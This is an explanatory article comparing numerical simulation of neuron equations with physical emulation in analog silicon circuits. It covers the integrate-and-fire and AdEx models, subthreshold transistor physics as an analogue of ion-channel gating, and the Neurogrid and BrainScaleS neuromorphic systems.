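# Physical emulation of neurons in analog circuits versus numerical simulation of neural dynamics

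## Neurons as equations, and two ways to reproduce them

Neuroscientists and engineers reproduce the electrical behaviour of a nerve cell, or neuron, in two ways. In numerical simulation, a computer calculates, step by step, numbers that represent the changing state of a neuron or a network. In physical emulation, an engineer builds a circuit whose voltages and currents obey the same equations as the neuron. Such a circuit is called a silicon neuron. The broader term "neuromorphic" describes any hardware modelled on nervous systems, whether or not it uses physical emulation.

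Silicon neurons interest philosophers as well as engineers. A circuit that charges and discharges like a neuron's membrane looks less like a description of a neuron than a numerical simulation does. How much weight that impression deserves depends partly on what the equations capture and omit.

### What a neuron does electrically

Like any cell, a neuron has an outer membrane, a film two fatty molecules thick with salty water on both sides. The water conducts electricity but the film's oily middle hardly does, so the membrane is a capacitor, a device that stores charge on two surfaces with an insulator between them. In UEN Pressbooks' *The Equivalent Circuit Model of the Neuronal Membrane*, the surfaces are the charged heads of the fatty molecules and the insulator is their tails. The film stores a lot of charge for its size because it is so thin. Its capacitance is about 1 microfarad per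 square centimetre, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Bioelectricity*.

Proteins called ion channels cross the insulating membrane and form water-filled pores, through which charged atoms (ions) such as sodium and potassium can pass. Many channels open only under particular conditions. The few that are open at rest, called leak channels in teaching material from Stony Brook University, mostly pass potassium. Because the cell keeps potassium concentrated inside, potassium drifts out through these channels, taking positive charge with it, until the inside is negative enough to hold the rest back. The voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential, rests near −70 millivolts in many neurons.

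If some input raises the potential far enough, sodium channels open. Sodium rushes in, which raises the potential further and opens more sodium channels. About a millisecond later the sodium channels have shut, potassium has flowed out, and the potential has fallen back. This brief pulse is called a spike, or action potential, and most neurons use it to signal. In 1939 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley pushed an electrode down the inside of a squid nerve fibre and found, as Huxley (2002) recalled, that the interior went from about −45 millivolts at rest to about +40 at the peak of the spike.

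A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses the arriving spike releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. Modellers commonly write a synapse as a conductance that jumps at each incoming spike and then decays exponentially. In *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness*, for instance, a spike from an excitatory neuron adds 1 nanosiemens and one from an inhibitory neuron adds 5. (The siemens measures conductance and is the inverse of the ohm.)

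### The equations

Current that enters a patch of membrane can charge the capacitor or escape through the leak, and it has nowhere else to go. This bookkeeping gives the membrane equation, here in the notation that most of the literature uses:

C dV/dt = −g_L (V − E_L) + I

V is the membrane potential, C the capacitance and I the input current from synapses or an experimenter's electrode. The left side is the current that charges the capacitor. On the right, g_L is the leak conductance and E_L the resting potential. The leak pulls V back towards E_L, more strongly the further V is from it. Without input, V decays to rest exponentially with a time constant τ = C/g_L. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of an online textbook from the Swiss university EPFL, gives a τ of around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. τ doesn't depend on the size of the membrane patch, because doubling the area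 doubles both C and g_L. The French physiologist Louis Lapicque noticed this in 1907, when he compared a leaky capacitor with his measurements on frog nerves.

This equation does not produce spikes, so the leaky integrate-and-fire model adds them by rule. When V reaches a threshold, the modeller records the time of a spike and resets V to a lower value. The model leaves out the spike's shape. EPFL justifies this by arguing that a given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so only their presence and timing can carry information. Abbott (1999), in *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, credited Lapicque with the threshold and the reset too. Brunel and van Rossum (2007) disagreed in *Lapicque's 1907 paper*, a commentary published alongside a translation of the original. They report that Lapicque offered no hypothesis about how the membrane resets, and they date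 the full model to the 1960s. Their reading seems safer.

The adaptive exponential model, or AdEx, is the one that matters most for the hardware. Brette and Gerstner introduced it in *Adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model as an effective description of neuronal activity* (2005). It has two equations:

C dV/dt = −g_L (V − E_L) + g_L Δ_T exp((V − V_T)/Δ_T) − w + I

τ_w dw/dt = a (V − E_L) − w

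The leak and input terms are the same as before. The exponential term represents the current through the sodium channels that open as a spike begins. With a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens and a slope factor Δ_T of 2 millivolts, it contributes 20 picoamperes when V is at the effective threshold V_T, and nearly 3,000 picoamperes when V is 10 millivolts higher. V therefore rises faster and faster until it reaches a cut-off, where the model resets V to a fixed value V_r and increases w by a fixed amount b.

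The variable w is an adaptation current, which usually opposes the input. It follows the voltage with strength a and relaxes with its own time constant τ_w, often much longer than the membrane's. Each spike resets V to the same value but adds b to w. When b is large, these increases accumulate and the neuron fires more and more slowly under a steady input. Naud, Marcille and colleagues (2008), in *Firing patterns in the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model*, changed only the parameters and obtained eight firing patterns, including regular spiking, bursting, and irregular firing under a constant current.

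Brette and Gerstner compared AdEx with a more detailed model, and AdEx predicted the timing of 96% of the spikes to within 2 milliseconds. The fits that Naud and colleagues made to recordings from cortical neurons are better evidence of how well AdEx matches real cells.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952, based on squid axons, gives the membrane separate sodium and potassium conductances that change with voltage and time. Three further differential equations govern these conductances, and the model produces the spike and its shape without a separate rule for when a spike occurs.

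### One neuron, calculated

In this example, a neuron follows the plain leaky integrate-and-fire model, with a capacitance of 200 picofarads, which corresponds to about 0.02 square millimetres of membrane, and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens. Naud and colleagues use the same two values in their example of regular spiking. The threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, and a steady current of 200 picoamperes switches on while the neuron is at rest.

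The time constant is 200 pF / 10 nS = 20 milliseconds. If the neuron never fired, its potential would settle 200 pA / 10 nS = 20 millivolts above rest, the level at which the leak carries off the whole input. Writing v for the height above rest in millivolts and t for the time in milliseconds, the solution is

v(t) = 20 (1 − e^(−t/20))

This reaches 15 when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so the first spike comes at t = 20 ln 4 = 27.7 milliseconds. If the reset returns v to zero, the neuron fires about 36 times a second.

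Most cases that anyone cares about have no such formula. The exponential term in AdEx rules one out, and in a network the input depends on what thousands of other neurons have just done. A computer therefore moves forward in small steps. The simplest recipe, Euler's method, treats the rate of change as constant for the length of one step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds the rule for this neuron is

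new v = old v + (0.1/20) × (20 − old v)

| Step | Time (ms) | v by Euler's method (mV) | v by the formula (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.0998 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1995 | 0.1990 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2985 | 0.2978 |
| 276 | 27.6 | 14.986 | 14.968 |
| 277 | 27.7 | 15.011 | 14.994 |

At step 277, v exceeds 15, so the computer records a spike and resets v to zero. The true crossing comes a few hundredths of a millisecond later. Euler's method slightly overestimates v here because it uses the slope at the start of each step, and the slope decreases during the step. With a step of 10 milliseconds, the same rule gives v values of 0, 10 and 15, and the spike occurs at 20 milliseconds, almost 8 milliseconds too early.

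The modeller chooses the time step, and a wrong choice changes the simulated behaviour. *Impact of sub and supra-threshold adaptation currents in networks of spiking neurons* used a fixed step of 0.1 milliseconds for a network of AdEx-type neurons. The AdEx model *aeif_psc_alpha* in NEST, a widely used simulator, uses a more accurate method that adjusts its own step, which helps when the exponential term grows rapidly.

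Numerical simulation does not require electronics. In 1951 Cambridge's EDSAC computer was out of service for six months, so Huxley used a hand-cranked Brunsviga calculator to find out whether the new equations would produce a spike. His stepping method was more elaborate than Euler's, and he wrote down each result before calculating the next. Brown (2022), in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, gives perhaps 8 hours of work for a spike in a stretch of axon held at one common voltage, and three weeks for a spike that travels. The Physiological Society's *Hodgkin and Huxley's modelling of the action potential* reports over a million calculations, each to six decimal places. Any error would have carried into every later step, so the procedure had to include checks. The work produced a spike on paper without the calculator ever having a membrane potential.

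### The same neuron, built

A circuit has a 200-picofarad capacitor in parallel with a 100-megohm resistor, whose conductance is 10 nanosiemens, and receives a current of 200 picoamperes. At first the capacitor takes all the current, and its voltage rises by 1 millivolt per millisecond. As the voltage rises, the resistor takes more of the current, so the rise slows. At 10 millivolts, the resistor takes half the current. After 27.7 milliseconds, the voltage is 15 millivolts.

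To spike, the circuit also needs a comparator, whose output flips when one voltage passes another, and a switch that the comparator closes to drain the capacitor. By the time the switch closes, the source has delivered about 5.5 picocoulombs of charge. About 2.5 have leaked through the resistor, and the switch removes the remaining 3.

The bench circuit does not multiply anything by 0.005, store a 15 in a register, or advance in time steps. Its charge is carried by discrete electrons, each of which shifts the capacitor's voltage by less than a billionth of a volt, but this graininess is a property of charge, not part of a method of calculation. The circuit has its own errors. A capacitor that is 5% too large makes the time constant 5% too long, and no choice of time step can correct that.

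Analog and digital circuits both run on electricity, but they represent the variables in an equation differently. An analog circuit represents a variable with a continuously variable quantity, such as a voltage. A digital circuit distinguishes only high voltages from low ones, and patterns of highs and lows encode numbers. When a digital computer reaches step 276, it stores the value 14.986 as a string of bits in memory. It uses the same two voltage levels to store any other value, so no voltage in the machine gradually rises as the simulated neuron approaches threshold.

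Working chips often combine the two approaches, and engineers call this mixed-signal hardware. One example is BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel, 2026) describes the chip's 512 neuron circuits, which emulate the AdEx equations in continuous time and, in that study, ran a thousand times faster than biology. Digital logic carries the spikes between neurons and sets up the experiment. A user chooses most of a neuron's parameters as whole numbers between 0 and 1022, which the chip converts into steady currents and voltages. The chip therefore stores these settings as numbers, but not the neuron's state.

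The chip also matches the equations less closely than a bench circuit does. *Complex Neuron Dynamics with a Silicon Adaptive Exponential Integrate-and-Fire Neuron*, by the chip's makers, Electronic Visions, describes the silicon neuron as two coupled capacitor-and-resistor circuits, one for V and one for adaptation. The adaptation variable w is a current in the equations, but the chip keeps it as a voltage and converts it to a current on the way to the membrane. A model parameter also does not always correspond to exactly one circuit setting.

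The same material has students produce adaptation and bursting in silicon. *Firing patterns in the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model* (Schmitt and Billaudelle, 2022) calculates these patterns numerically with an ordinary simulation program. An AdEx calculation that starts from the same numbers and includes no random term gives the same spikes every time. But when Kaiser and colleagues ran one silicon neuron five times with identical settings, the spikes lined up at the start of the stimulus and then drifted apart.

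One natural view is that the computer has a model of the neuron while the chip has the real thing in another material, and the history of the equations gives this some support. Hodgkin and Huxley had hoped to find the mechanism by which ions cross the membrane. Brown recounts that they failed and settled for mathematics without an underlying mechanism, and *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* says that their papers never mention ion channels. Their published equations describe capacitance, conductance and voltage. A circuit physically has all three, whereas Huxley's calculator had none of them in the relevant places.

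But the equations are so general that systems very unlike neurons also satisfy them. A water tank that leaks in proportion to its depth obeys the membrane equation as well as a capacitor does, though few people would call it a nerve cell. A silicon circuit at least shares the neuron's voltages, but it has no ions, proteins or chemical synapses. The equations don't determine whether these are essential to a neuron or just the materials biological neurons happen to be made of. The philosopher John Searle distinguished simulating a process from duplicating it, and it is hard to say which a silicon neuron does.

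## How a transistor below threshold resembles an ion channel

A capacitor and a resistor are enough to imitate a membrane at rest. Spikes also need sodium channels, which open steeply as the membrane potential rises, so a silicon neuron needs a part whose current grows steeply with voltage. An ordinary transistor behaves this way at very low current. The same statistical law explains the steep response of both the transistor and the ion channel, and the engineers who built the first silicon neurons started from this fact.

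### Current through a transistor

Nearly all chips use MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistors. Each has two terminals, the source and the drain, joined by a strip of silicon. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the strip on a thin insulating layer. In a digital circuit, a gate voltage above a certain threshold fills the strip with electrons and switches the transistor on. This threshold is unrelated to a neuron's firing threshold. Below the transistor's threshold, a small current still flows. Digital designers treat this current as a nuisance, but analog designers can use it. Running a transistor this way is called subthreshold operation.

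An electron in the source must climb an energy barrier to enter the strip. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies that follows the Boltzmann distribution: the share with enough energy to clear a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The electrons that get in then diffuse across to the drain. Raising the gate voltage lowers the barrier in proportion, so the current grows exponentially. Hynna and Boahen (2007), in *Thermodynamically Equivalent Silicon Models of Voltage-Dependent Ion Channels*, write it as

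I = I_0 (e^((κV_G − V_S)/U_T) − e^((κV_G − V_D)/U_T))

V_G, V_S and V_D are the gate, source and drain voltages, measured relative to the silicon underneath. I_0 is a baseline current that depends on the manufacturing process. The thermal voltage U_T = kT/q, where q is the charge of one electron, is 25.4 millivolts at room temperature. κ, about 0.7, is the fraction of a change in gate voltage that reaches the surface of the strip.

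The first exponential represents electrons that enter from the source, and the second represents those that enter from the drain. Once the drain is about 100 millivolts above the source, the second is negligible. The current then grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) each time the gate voltage rises by U_T/κ, or about 36 millivolts. This exponential law holds over many orders of magnitude of current, up to about 100 nanoamperes in the smallest transistors of the late 1980s. Near threshold, the electrons in the strip begin to limit one another, and the current grows only as the square of the voltage.

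### Opening an ion channel

An ion channel opens when its protein changes shape. This moves charged parts of the protein through the electric field across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley postulated such charged gating particles in 1952 and predicted that their movement would produce a small current. Physiologists first recorded these gating currents in 1973, as the review *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating* recounts. The recordings showed that the charges physically exist and were not just assumed to fit the data.

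In the simplest case a channel has one closed and one open state, and opening moves z elementary charges across the full membrane potential. Raising the potential by ΔV lowers the energy of the open state, relative to the closed one, by zqΔV. The Boltzmann distribution then gives the fraction of channels that are open:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(V − V_half)/U_T))

V_half is the potential at which half of the channels are open. Well below V_half, p grows exponentially with voltage, by a factor of e for every U_T/z. Above V_half the curve flattens because few closed channels remain, so the whole curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid.

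In the squid axon, the sodium conductance at the foot of this curve rises e-fold in about 4 millivolts. A transistor's current takes at least 25 millivolts, and usually nearer 40, to rise by the same factor. A 10-millivolt rise therefore multiplies the sodium conductance by about 12, while the same rise at a transistor's gate typically multiplies its current by 1.3.

The difference in steepness comes from gating charge. An e-fold rise in conductance over 4 millivolts implies a gating charge, z, of about 6, which several gating particles can share. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* describes how Hodgkin and Huxley inferred, from the way the potassium conductance rises and falls, that several independent particles must all be in the permissive position before a channel conducts. The probabilities multiply, so the exponents add, and three particles with two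 charges each make the foot of the curve as steep as one particle with six. In a transistor, each electron carries one charge, and the gate's incomplete control reduces the effective charge to about 0.7. No adjustment of the circuit's settings can make a single transistor's response steeper than that.

### Mead's parallel

Hynna and Boahen credit Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and his 1989 textbook with the observation that transistors and ion channels work on similar principles. In *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* (1989), Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues, including Mead, named exponentials among the functions that arise in both membranes and transistors from the physics of energy barriers. Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) has four plots. Two show the current through populations of ion channels, a third shows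 how fast packets of neurotransmitter reach the far side of a synapse as the potential on the near side changes, and the fourth shows the current of a transistor. All four curves are exponential over part of their range, and Mead called the transistor's curve "hauntingly similar" to the others.

Mead estimated that a digital machine of the time switched about 10,000 transistors to carry out one operation, using each transistor only as a 1 or a 0. A single subthreshold transistor produces a current that depends exponentially on its gate voltage. Currents that meet at a wire add up, and a capacitor accumulates them over time. Mead therefore proposed using these effects as the elementary operations of what he called neuromorphic systems.

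An exponential looks the same at any steepness once the voltage axis is stretched to fit, so the plots look alike despite the difference between 4 millivolts and 36. Mead's explanation also needs refining. He wrote that the ions in nervous tissue have Boltzmann-distributed energies and that a barrier therefore makes their current exponential. For voltage-gated channels, though, the barrier that matters is the one the protein must cross to change shape, and the ions pass through only after the pore has opened. In the lecture slides *Neuromorphic Integrated Bioelectronics*, Cauwenberghs draws the parallel more carefully, applying the Boltzmann distribution to the charge carriers in the transistor and to the channel itself in the membrane. In this version, an electron entering the strip corresponds to a gating particle, and nothing in the transistor corresponds to a sodium ion.

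### The silicon neuron of 1991

Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas put the parallel to work in *A silicon neuron* (1991), which reports an analog chip that imitates the ion currents behind a spike. Their later patent gives the circuits in detail (Douglas and Mahowald, in *Silicon neuron*). Its central component is a differential pair: two transistors that share one fixed current I_b. The first has the membrane voltage V on its gate and the second a threshold voltage V_k that the user sets. Each takes a share in proportion to its own exponential, so the first receives

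I_b / (1 + e^(−κ(V − V_k)/U_T))

This is the Boltzmann formula for the fraction of open channels, with κ in place of z. Two transistors and a current source reproduce the sigmoid without calculating it. I_b sets the maximum conductance.

The pair's output controls another transistor, which connects the membrane capacitor to a fixed supply voltage. That voltage represents the ion's reversal potential, the membrane potential at which there is no net flow of the ion. The potassium circuit has one differential pair, and the sodium circuit has two, one to switch the current on and a slower one to switch it off. The two circuits act in the same order as a cell's sodium and potassium channels, producing a spike without a rule for when to fire or where to reset.

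Douglas and Mahowald compensated for the difference in gating charge by enlarging the voltages. They took the charge, z, to be 7 for a channel and about 0.65 for a transistor, a ratio of roughly ten. In a cell, the reversal potentials are about −100 millivolts for potassium and +50 millivolts for sodium, a span of 150 millivolts. On the chip they are 1.5 and 3.0 volts, a span ten times as wide. Each channel therefore opens over about the same fraction of the neuron's working range as in a cell.

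The chip produced spikes with these two currents. To imitate a cortical neuron, Douglas and Mahowald added a calcium current and two more potassium currents, one of which grows with the calcium level and slows the firing. They then compared the circuit with a neuron from a cat's visual cortex, recorded in a dish while they injected current. The silicon neuron reproduced the cell's adaptation and how its firing rate depended on input strength. The side-by-side plots show that the patterns agree but don't quantify the error. The prototype took up less than 0.1 square millimetres and used 60 microwatts, including the measurement amplifiers.

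The patent describes the silicon neuron as emulating biology "directly in its device physics, rather than by modelling a mathematical abstraction". That is fair for the sigmoid but much less so for the rest of the circuit. Hodgkin and Huxley multiplied sodium activation by inactivation. Douglas and Mahowald chose to subtract one from the other because this gave them an extra parameter to adjust, and they added a rectifier to stop the conductance going negative. The delays come from filters whose time constant the user sets, whereas in a real channel the delay depends on the voltage, for the same reason that the open fraction does.

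### A channel in eight transistors

Hynna and Boahen set out to supply that missing dependence. It matters to the shape of a spike: the time constant with which sodium channels inactivate is about 8 milliseconds just below threshold and 1 millisecond at the peak. Hynna and Boahen began from the equation for a population of gating particles, a fraction u of which are open:

du/dt = α(1 − u) − βu

The opening rate α and the closing rate β each depend exponentially on the height of a barrier. Depolarisation, a rise in the membrane potential, lowers the barrier to opening and raises the one to closing. At a steady potential, u settles at α/(α + β) with a time constant of 1/(α + β). Plotted against potential, the settled value gives the sigmoid, while the time constant gives a bell-shaped curve because the channels respond most slowly at intermediate potentials, where neither rate is large.

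A single transistor can't model both opening and closing, because its gate shifts the barriers at its two ends in the same direction. Hynna and Boahen therefore connected two transistors to one capacitor, one to charge it at the opening rate and the other to discharge it at the closing rate. A rising membrane voltage raises the first transistor's gate voltage and lowers the second's.

The circuit would still have to multiply α by (1 − u) and β by u, which takes extra transistors. Hynna and Boahen avoided this by letting the capacitor's voltage represent the logarithm of u. With x = ln u, dividing the gating equation by u gives

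dx/dt = α(e^(−x) − 1) − β

The expression in brackets has the same form as the transistor equation, an exponential in the source voltage minus an exponential in the drain voltage. If the opening transistor's source is connected to the capacitor and its drain is held at a fixed voltage, its current has this form. The closing transistor supplies the constant β. A final transistor, with the capacitor's voltage on its gate, turns the logarithm back into a current.

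The complete channel has eight transistors, four of which only invert the membrane voltage for the closing side. Hynna and Boahen had it manufactured and tested it as a physiologist would test a cell, by stepping the membrane voltage to different levels and recording the current. The steady current followed a sigmoid with a slope parameter (the counterpart of U_T/z) of 28.8 millivolts, close to the predicted value of about 28. A bell curve fitted the time constant less well. One of the curve's parameters was 72 millivolts instead of the expected 125, perhaps because κ varies with voltage. The output current was proportional to u to the power 0.7, and correcting the exponent would take many more transistors.

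Hynna and Boahen call the transistor a "thermodynamic isomorph" of a gating particle. This claim is stronger than Mead's, and the circuit largely justifies it, because real barriers in the silicon set the rates as well as the resting level. However, the channel model it matches is simplified. Sigg (2014) treats the older barrier theory as one of three approaches to channel gating, alongside molecular dynamics and statistical thermodynamics. In the version Hynna and Boahen used, barrier heights change linearly with voltage, so the predicted time constants shrink towards zero at extreme voltages, which doesn't happen in cells. They added a transistor to cap the opening rate. The circuit's slope parameter of 28.8 millivolts corresponds to a gating charge of 0.9, compared with about 6 for the squid's sodium conductance. The circuit's slope is set by κ and the electron's fixed charge, whereas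 slopes vary among channel proteins with different structures.

### What has no counterpart in the silicon

Sodium channels pass sodium and largely exclude potassium, and potassium channels do the reverse. In a silicon neuron, the sodium and potassium currents both consist of electrons, and the transistors that carry them do not select for particular ions. The designer determines which ion a current represents by choosing the supply voltage it is connected to.

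That supply voltage also replaces the concentration gradient. In a cell, the reversal potential of a singly charged positive ion is U_T ln(c_out/c_in), where c_out and c_in are its concentrations outside and inside. A potassium concentration twenty times higher inside than outside gives about −75 millivolts. Every spike slightly depletes the gradient, and the cell's pumps restore it. On the chip, an outside source holds the voltage fixed. For ions whose reversal potential is near rest, Douglas and Mahowald used an amplifier that draws its current from the chip's general power supply instead of through the terminal that represents the ion.

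In a neuron, the calcium ions that enter during a spike carry charge across the membrane, then accumulate inside and open potassium channels. The chip uses separate circuits for the charge and the concentration, and the concentration circuit has its own capacitor and scaling factor. A designer can therefore double one quantity without changing the other, which a cell cannot do.

Single channels open and shut at random. If each of 1,000 channels has a 10% chance of being open, about 100 will be, but the number will typically differ from that by 9 or 10, so the current fluctuates by nearly a tenth. Electrons also cross a transistor's barrier at random, but at 1 nanoampere about 6 million cross in a millisecond, and that count varies by only around 0.04%. Mead considered whether membranes might owe their efficiency to working with single molecules. He answered that nerves use channels in large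 populations, much as transistors use electrons, though he conceded that one channel can behave in far more complex ways than one electron. His answer is sound for large patches of membrane. Where channels are few, the noise is part of how the neuron behaves, and a circuit that represents the fraction u as a capacitor voltage leaves that noise out.

The transistor also lacks the channel's protein. A cell can make more channels, replace them or alter them chemically. The user of a chip can change bias voltages but can't add or replace circuits after the chip is made.

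### Which later circuits use the physics

Most of the neuron circuitry in the BrainScaleS chips runs above threshold, where the larger currents suit an accelerated system. The leak circuit follows the same equation as the membrane's leak but uses a different mechanism. An amplifier delivers a current roughly proportional to the difference between the membrane voltage and its resting value, with no diffusion down a concentration gradient. The exception is the exponential term of the AdEx model, which represents the foot of the sodium activation curve and is produced by a transistor operating below threshold. This exponential arises from a Boltzmann distribution, as it does in the membrane, though the chip must rescale the voltage to match the steepness.

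Neurogrid, a system from Boahen's group at Stanford, runs its analog neuron circuits below threshold and in real time. *Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention* (Benjamin et al., 2021) reports that parameters vary between neurons in a lognormal pattern. This is consistent with operation below threshold, where current depends exponentially on voltage, so small fixed differences in transistor voltage produce a lognormal spread.

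Yet Neurogrid does not emulate Boltzmann equations. Its spike-generating sodium current grows as the square of the voltage above rest. Its ion channels have opening and closing rates whose difference is proportional to the voltage and whose product is constant. The fraction of open channels therefore follows a sigmoid with much longer tails than a Boltzmann curve. Where a Boltzmann curve with the same midpoint slope has 0.03% of channels open, Neurogrid's curve has about 1.5%.

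Despite this difference, Neurogrid's spike times closely matched recordings from four types of cortical neuron, including cells that fire in bursts, once Benjamin et al. had chosen the parameters for the best fit. A circuit can therefore fire like a cortical cell without following the Boltzmann law of the cell's channels, so a good match in spike times is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

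## Networks of silicon neurons in Neurogrid and BrainScaleS

Silicon neurons form a network by sending spikes to one another. In the cortex, each neuron has its own axon, which branches to reach thousands of other cells. A flat chip has no room for that many separate wires. But a metal wire carries a pulse far faster than an axon does, so many silicon neurons can take turns on one wire. Each spike must then carry an address, a digital label that identifies the neuron that fired. Neurogrid and BrainScaleS both send spikes this way, and they differ mainly in how much circuitry they use for each synapse.

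### Neurogrid's shared synapses and dendrites

Boahen's group described Neurogrid in 2014. The board has 16 chips, each with 65,536 silicon neurons in a 256-by-256 array. Benjamin et al. report that it can run a million neurons with billions of synaptic connections in real time on a few watts.

There is no separate circuit for each of those connections. Neurogrid produces the exponentially decaying conductance of a synapse with a circuit that obeys

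τ_syn dg/dt = −g + g_sat p(t)

Here g is the conductance, τ_syn its decay time and g_sat its maximum. The pulse p(t) equals 1 for a short, fixed time after a spike arrives and 0 otherwise. Because the equation is linear, the summed conductance of a thousand synapses with the same decay time obeys the same equation, with all their pulses as input. So one circuit that receives all the spikes can replace the thousand, except that overlapping pulses can't push its conductance above g_sat. A Neurogrid neuron has up to four of these circuits, one for each type of synapse.

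The soma, the cell body where a neuron combines its inputs and fires, can't be shared in this way because its response isn't linear. Two neurons that each receive half the current needed for a spike do not produce one spike between them. Every neuron therefore has its own soma circuit.

Neurogrid also shares dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Transistors acting as resistors form a grid that connects neighbouring neurons on a chip. Current that enters at one point spreads through the grid and weakens exponentially with distance, as it does along a dendrite. With a typical setting, one delivered spike affects about a hundred neurons. Benjamin et al. modelled this on the cortex, where dendritic branches converge on the end of an axon, which forms a cluster of synapses there. The drawback of sharing is that connections using the same circuit all have the same strength,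 and neighbouring neurons receive much the same input.

A spike in Neurogrid starts as a continuous voltage in a soma. When this voltage reaches ten times the level at which spiking begins, the circuit registers a spike and resets. The chip then sends out the neuron's address as a digital code, and a separate memory supplies the grid positions to which that neuron projects. A tree-shaped network copies each position to all the chips that model the same area of cortex, and a small memory on each chip filters out unneeded copies. Each remaining copy selects a point in the chip's array and triggers the pulse p(t). The signal is then analog again, first as a conductance and then as a current that spreads through the grid and changes the voltage on the somas' capacitors.

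Benjamin et al. give the example of a neuron with 5,000 connections. The memory lists ten positions, and the digital network copies each to six layers of cells, making 60 deliveries instead of 5,000. In five of those layers, the grid then passes each input to a hundred neighbours. Earlier systems that made one delivery for every connection could not grow beyond millions of connections because the traffic filled the bus.

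In Neurogrid's largest demonstration, a million neurons inhibited one another through about 8 billion connections. Their collective activity settled into a rhythm of 3.7 cycles a second, although each neuron fired only 0.42 times a second on average. Each spike went to seven arrays, so the digital network handled roughly 3 million deliveries a second, instead of the about 3.5 billion it would have handled with one delivery per connection.

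### One spike through BrainScaleS-2

In BrainScaleS, each synapse has its own circuit. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, arranged in columns of 256, and each column feeds one of the chip's 512 AdEx neuron circuits. Spikes enter along the rows of the synapse array and act on the neurons through the columns.

*Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes how a spike reaches a synapse. The spike arrives as a 6-bit digital address, which goes to every synapse in a row. Each synapse compares it with a 6-bit address stored in its own digital memory. Up to 64 neurons can take turns sending spikes to a row, and each synapse responds to only one of them.

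If the addresses match, a digital-to-analog converter in the synapse produces a pulse of current that typically lasts 4 nanoseconds and whose height is proportional to the synapse's weight. The weight is the strength of the connection, which the synapse stores in static memory as a 6-bit number with 64 possible values.

The pulse draws charge from a long wire running down the column. An adjustable resistor restores the charge, and the wire's voltage recovers exponentially over a time about a thousand times longer than the pulse. Most of the capacitance that sets this decay comes from the wire. Each column has two such wires, usually one for excitatory and one for inhibitory input, and the pulses from different synapses add up on them. BrainScaleS-2 therefore relies on the same linearity as Neurogrid. Its synapses have individual weights and addresses but share the circuit that shapes the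 decay.

An amplifier turns the wire's voltage into a synaptic current that flows onto the membrane capacitor, where it joins the leak, exponential and adaptation currents. All of these currents are continuous. Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues measured a version of this circuit in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (2022). Its membrane capacitor has at most 2.47 picofarads, about an eightieth of the 200 picofarads in the bench circuit described earlier. They tried to reproduce the AdEx firing patterns on 128 of these circuits, mostly with parameters published by Naud and colleagues. After calibration, all 128 produced the intended patterns, with slight deviations in the number and timing of spikes.

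When the membrane voltage crosses the threshold, a comparator switches and the spike becomes digital again. Logic next to the neurons aligns the spike with a clock that ticks every 8 nanoseconds. Because the chip runs a thousand times faster than biology, each tick represents 8 microseconds of the neuron's time, much finer than the 100-microsecond steps in the earlier numerical example. Groups of up to 64 neurons share an output, so spikes that occur together have to queue. A router then sends the neuron's address to synapse rows on the same chip or off the chip. Within the chip, the address carries no record of when the neuron fired, so the synapse acts when the address arrives.

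Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) write in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network model operates. This is true of the membrane and the synaptic currents, but learning relies partly on digital calculation. An analog sensor in each synapse measures how closely the spikes of the sending and receiving neurons follow one another. A converter digitizes the measurements, and one of two small processors on the chip calculates new weights and writes them into the synapses' memory. Schemmel and colleagues say that the digital part "simulates" slow biological processes, such as changes in parameters.

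Even without learning, the synaptic weights are partly numerical and partly physical. In a brain, the strength of a synapse depends on lasting physical features, such as how many receptor channels it has. On the chip, it is a stored number that takes effect as a current for a few nanoseconds at a time. The neurons' settings also start as numbers, but the chip continuously uses them to refresh 24 capacitors per neuron. A leak conductance is therefore physically present as long as the network runs.

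### A whole wafer, and the synapses it loses

Manufacturers normally cut a round silicon wafer into separate chips. The first generation of BrainScaleS keeps the wafer whole and adds wiring between the chips. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) describes the wafer as 20 centimetres across, with 384 chips. It holds nearly 200,000 AdEx circuits and about 44 million synapse circuits, and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. A user can join up to 64 neuron circuits into one neuron with as many as 14,336 synapses.

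*Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a spike from outside the wafer enters as a packet with a 15-bit timestamp and a 9-bit label. The chip can hold the packet until its clock matches the timestamp. On the wafer, the spike travels as a train of 6 bits without a timestamp, and repeater circuits restore the signal at the edge of each chip. The circuit that feeds a row of synapses checks two of the address bits, and the synapse checks the other four. A match triggers a current pulse, whose height depends on a 4-bit weight and a scaling factor for the row. The pulse raises a conductance on the neuron's input, which changes the membrane voltage. When the neuron fires, the chip puts the neuron's 6-bit address on a bus.

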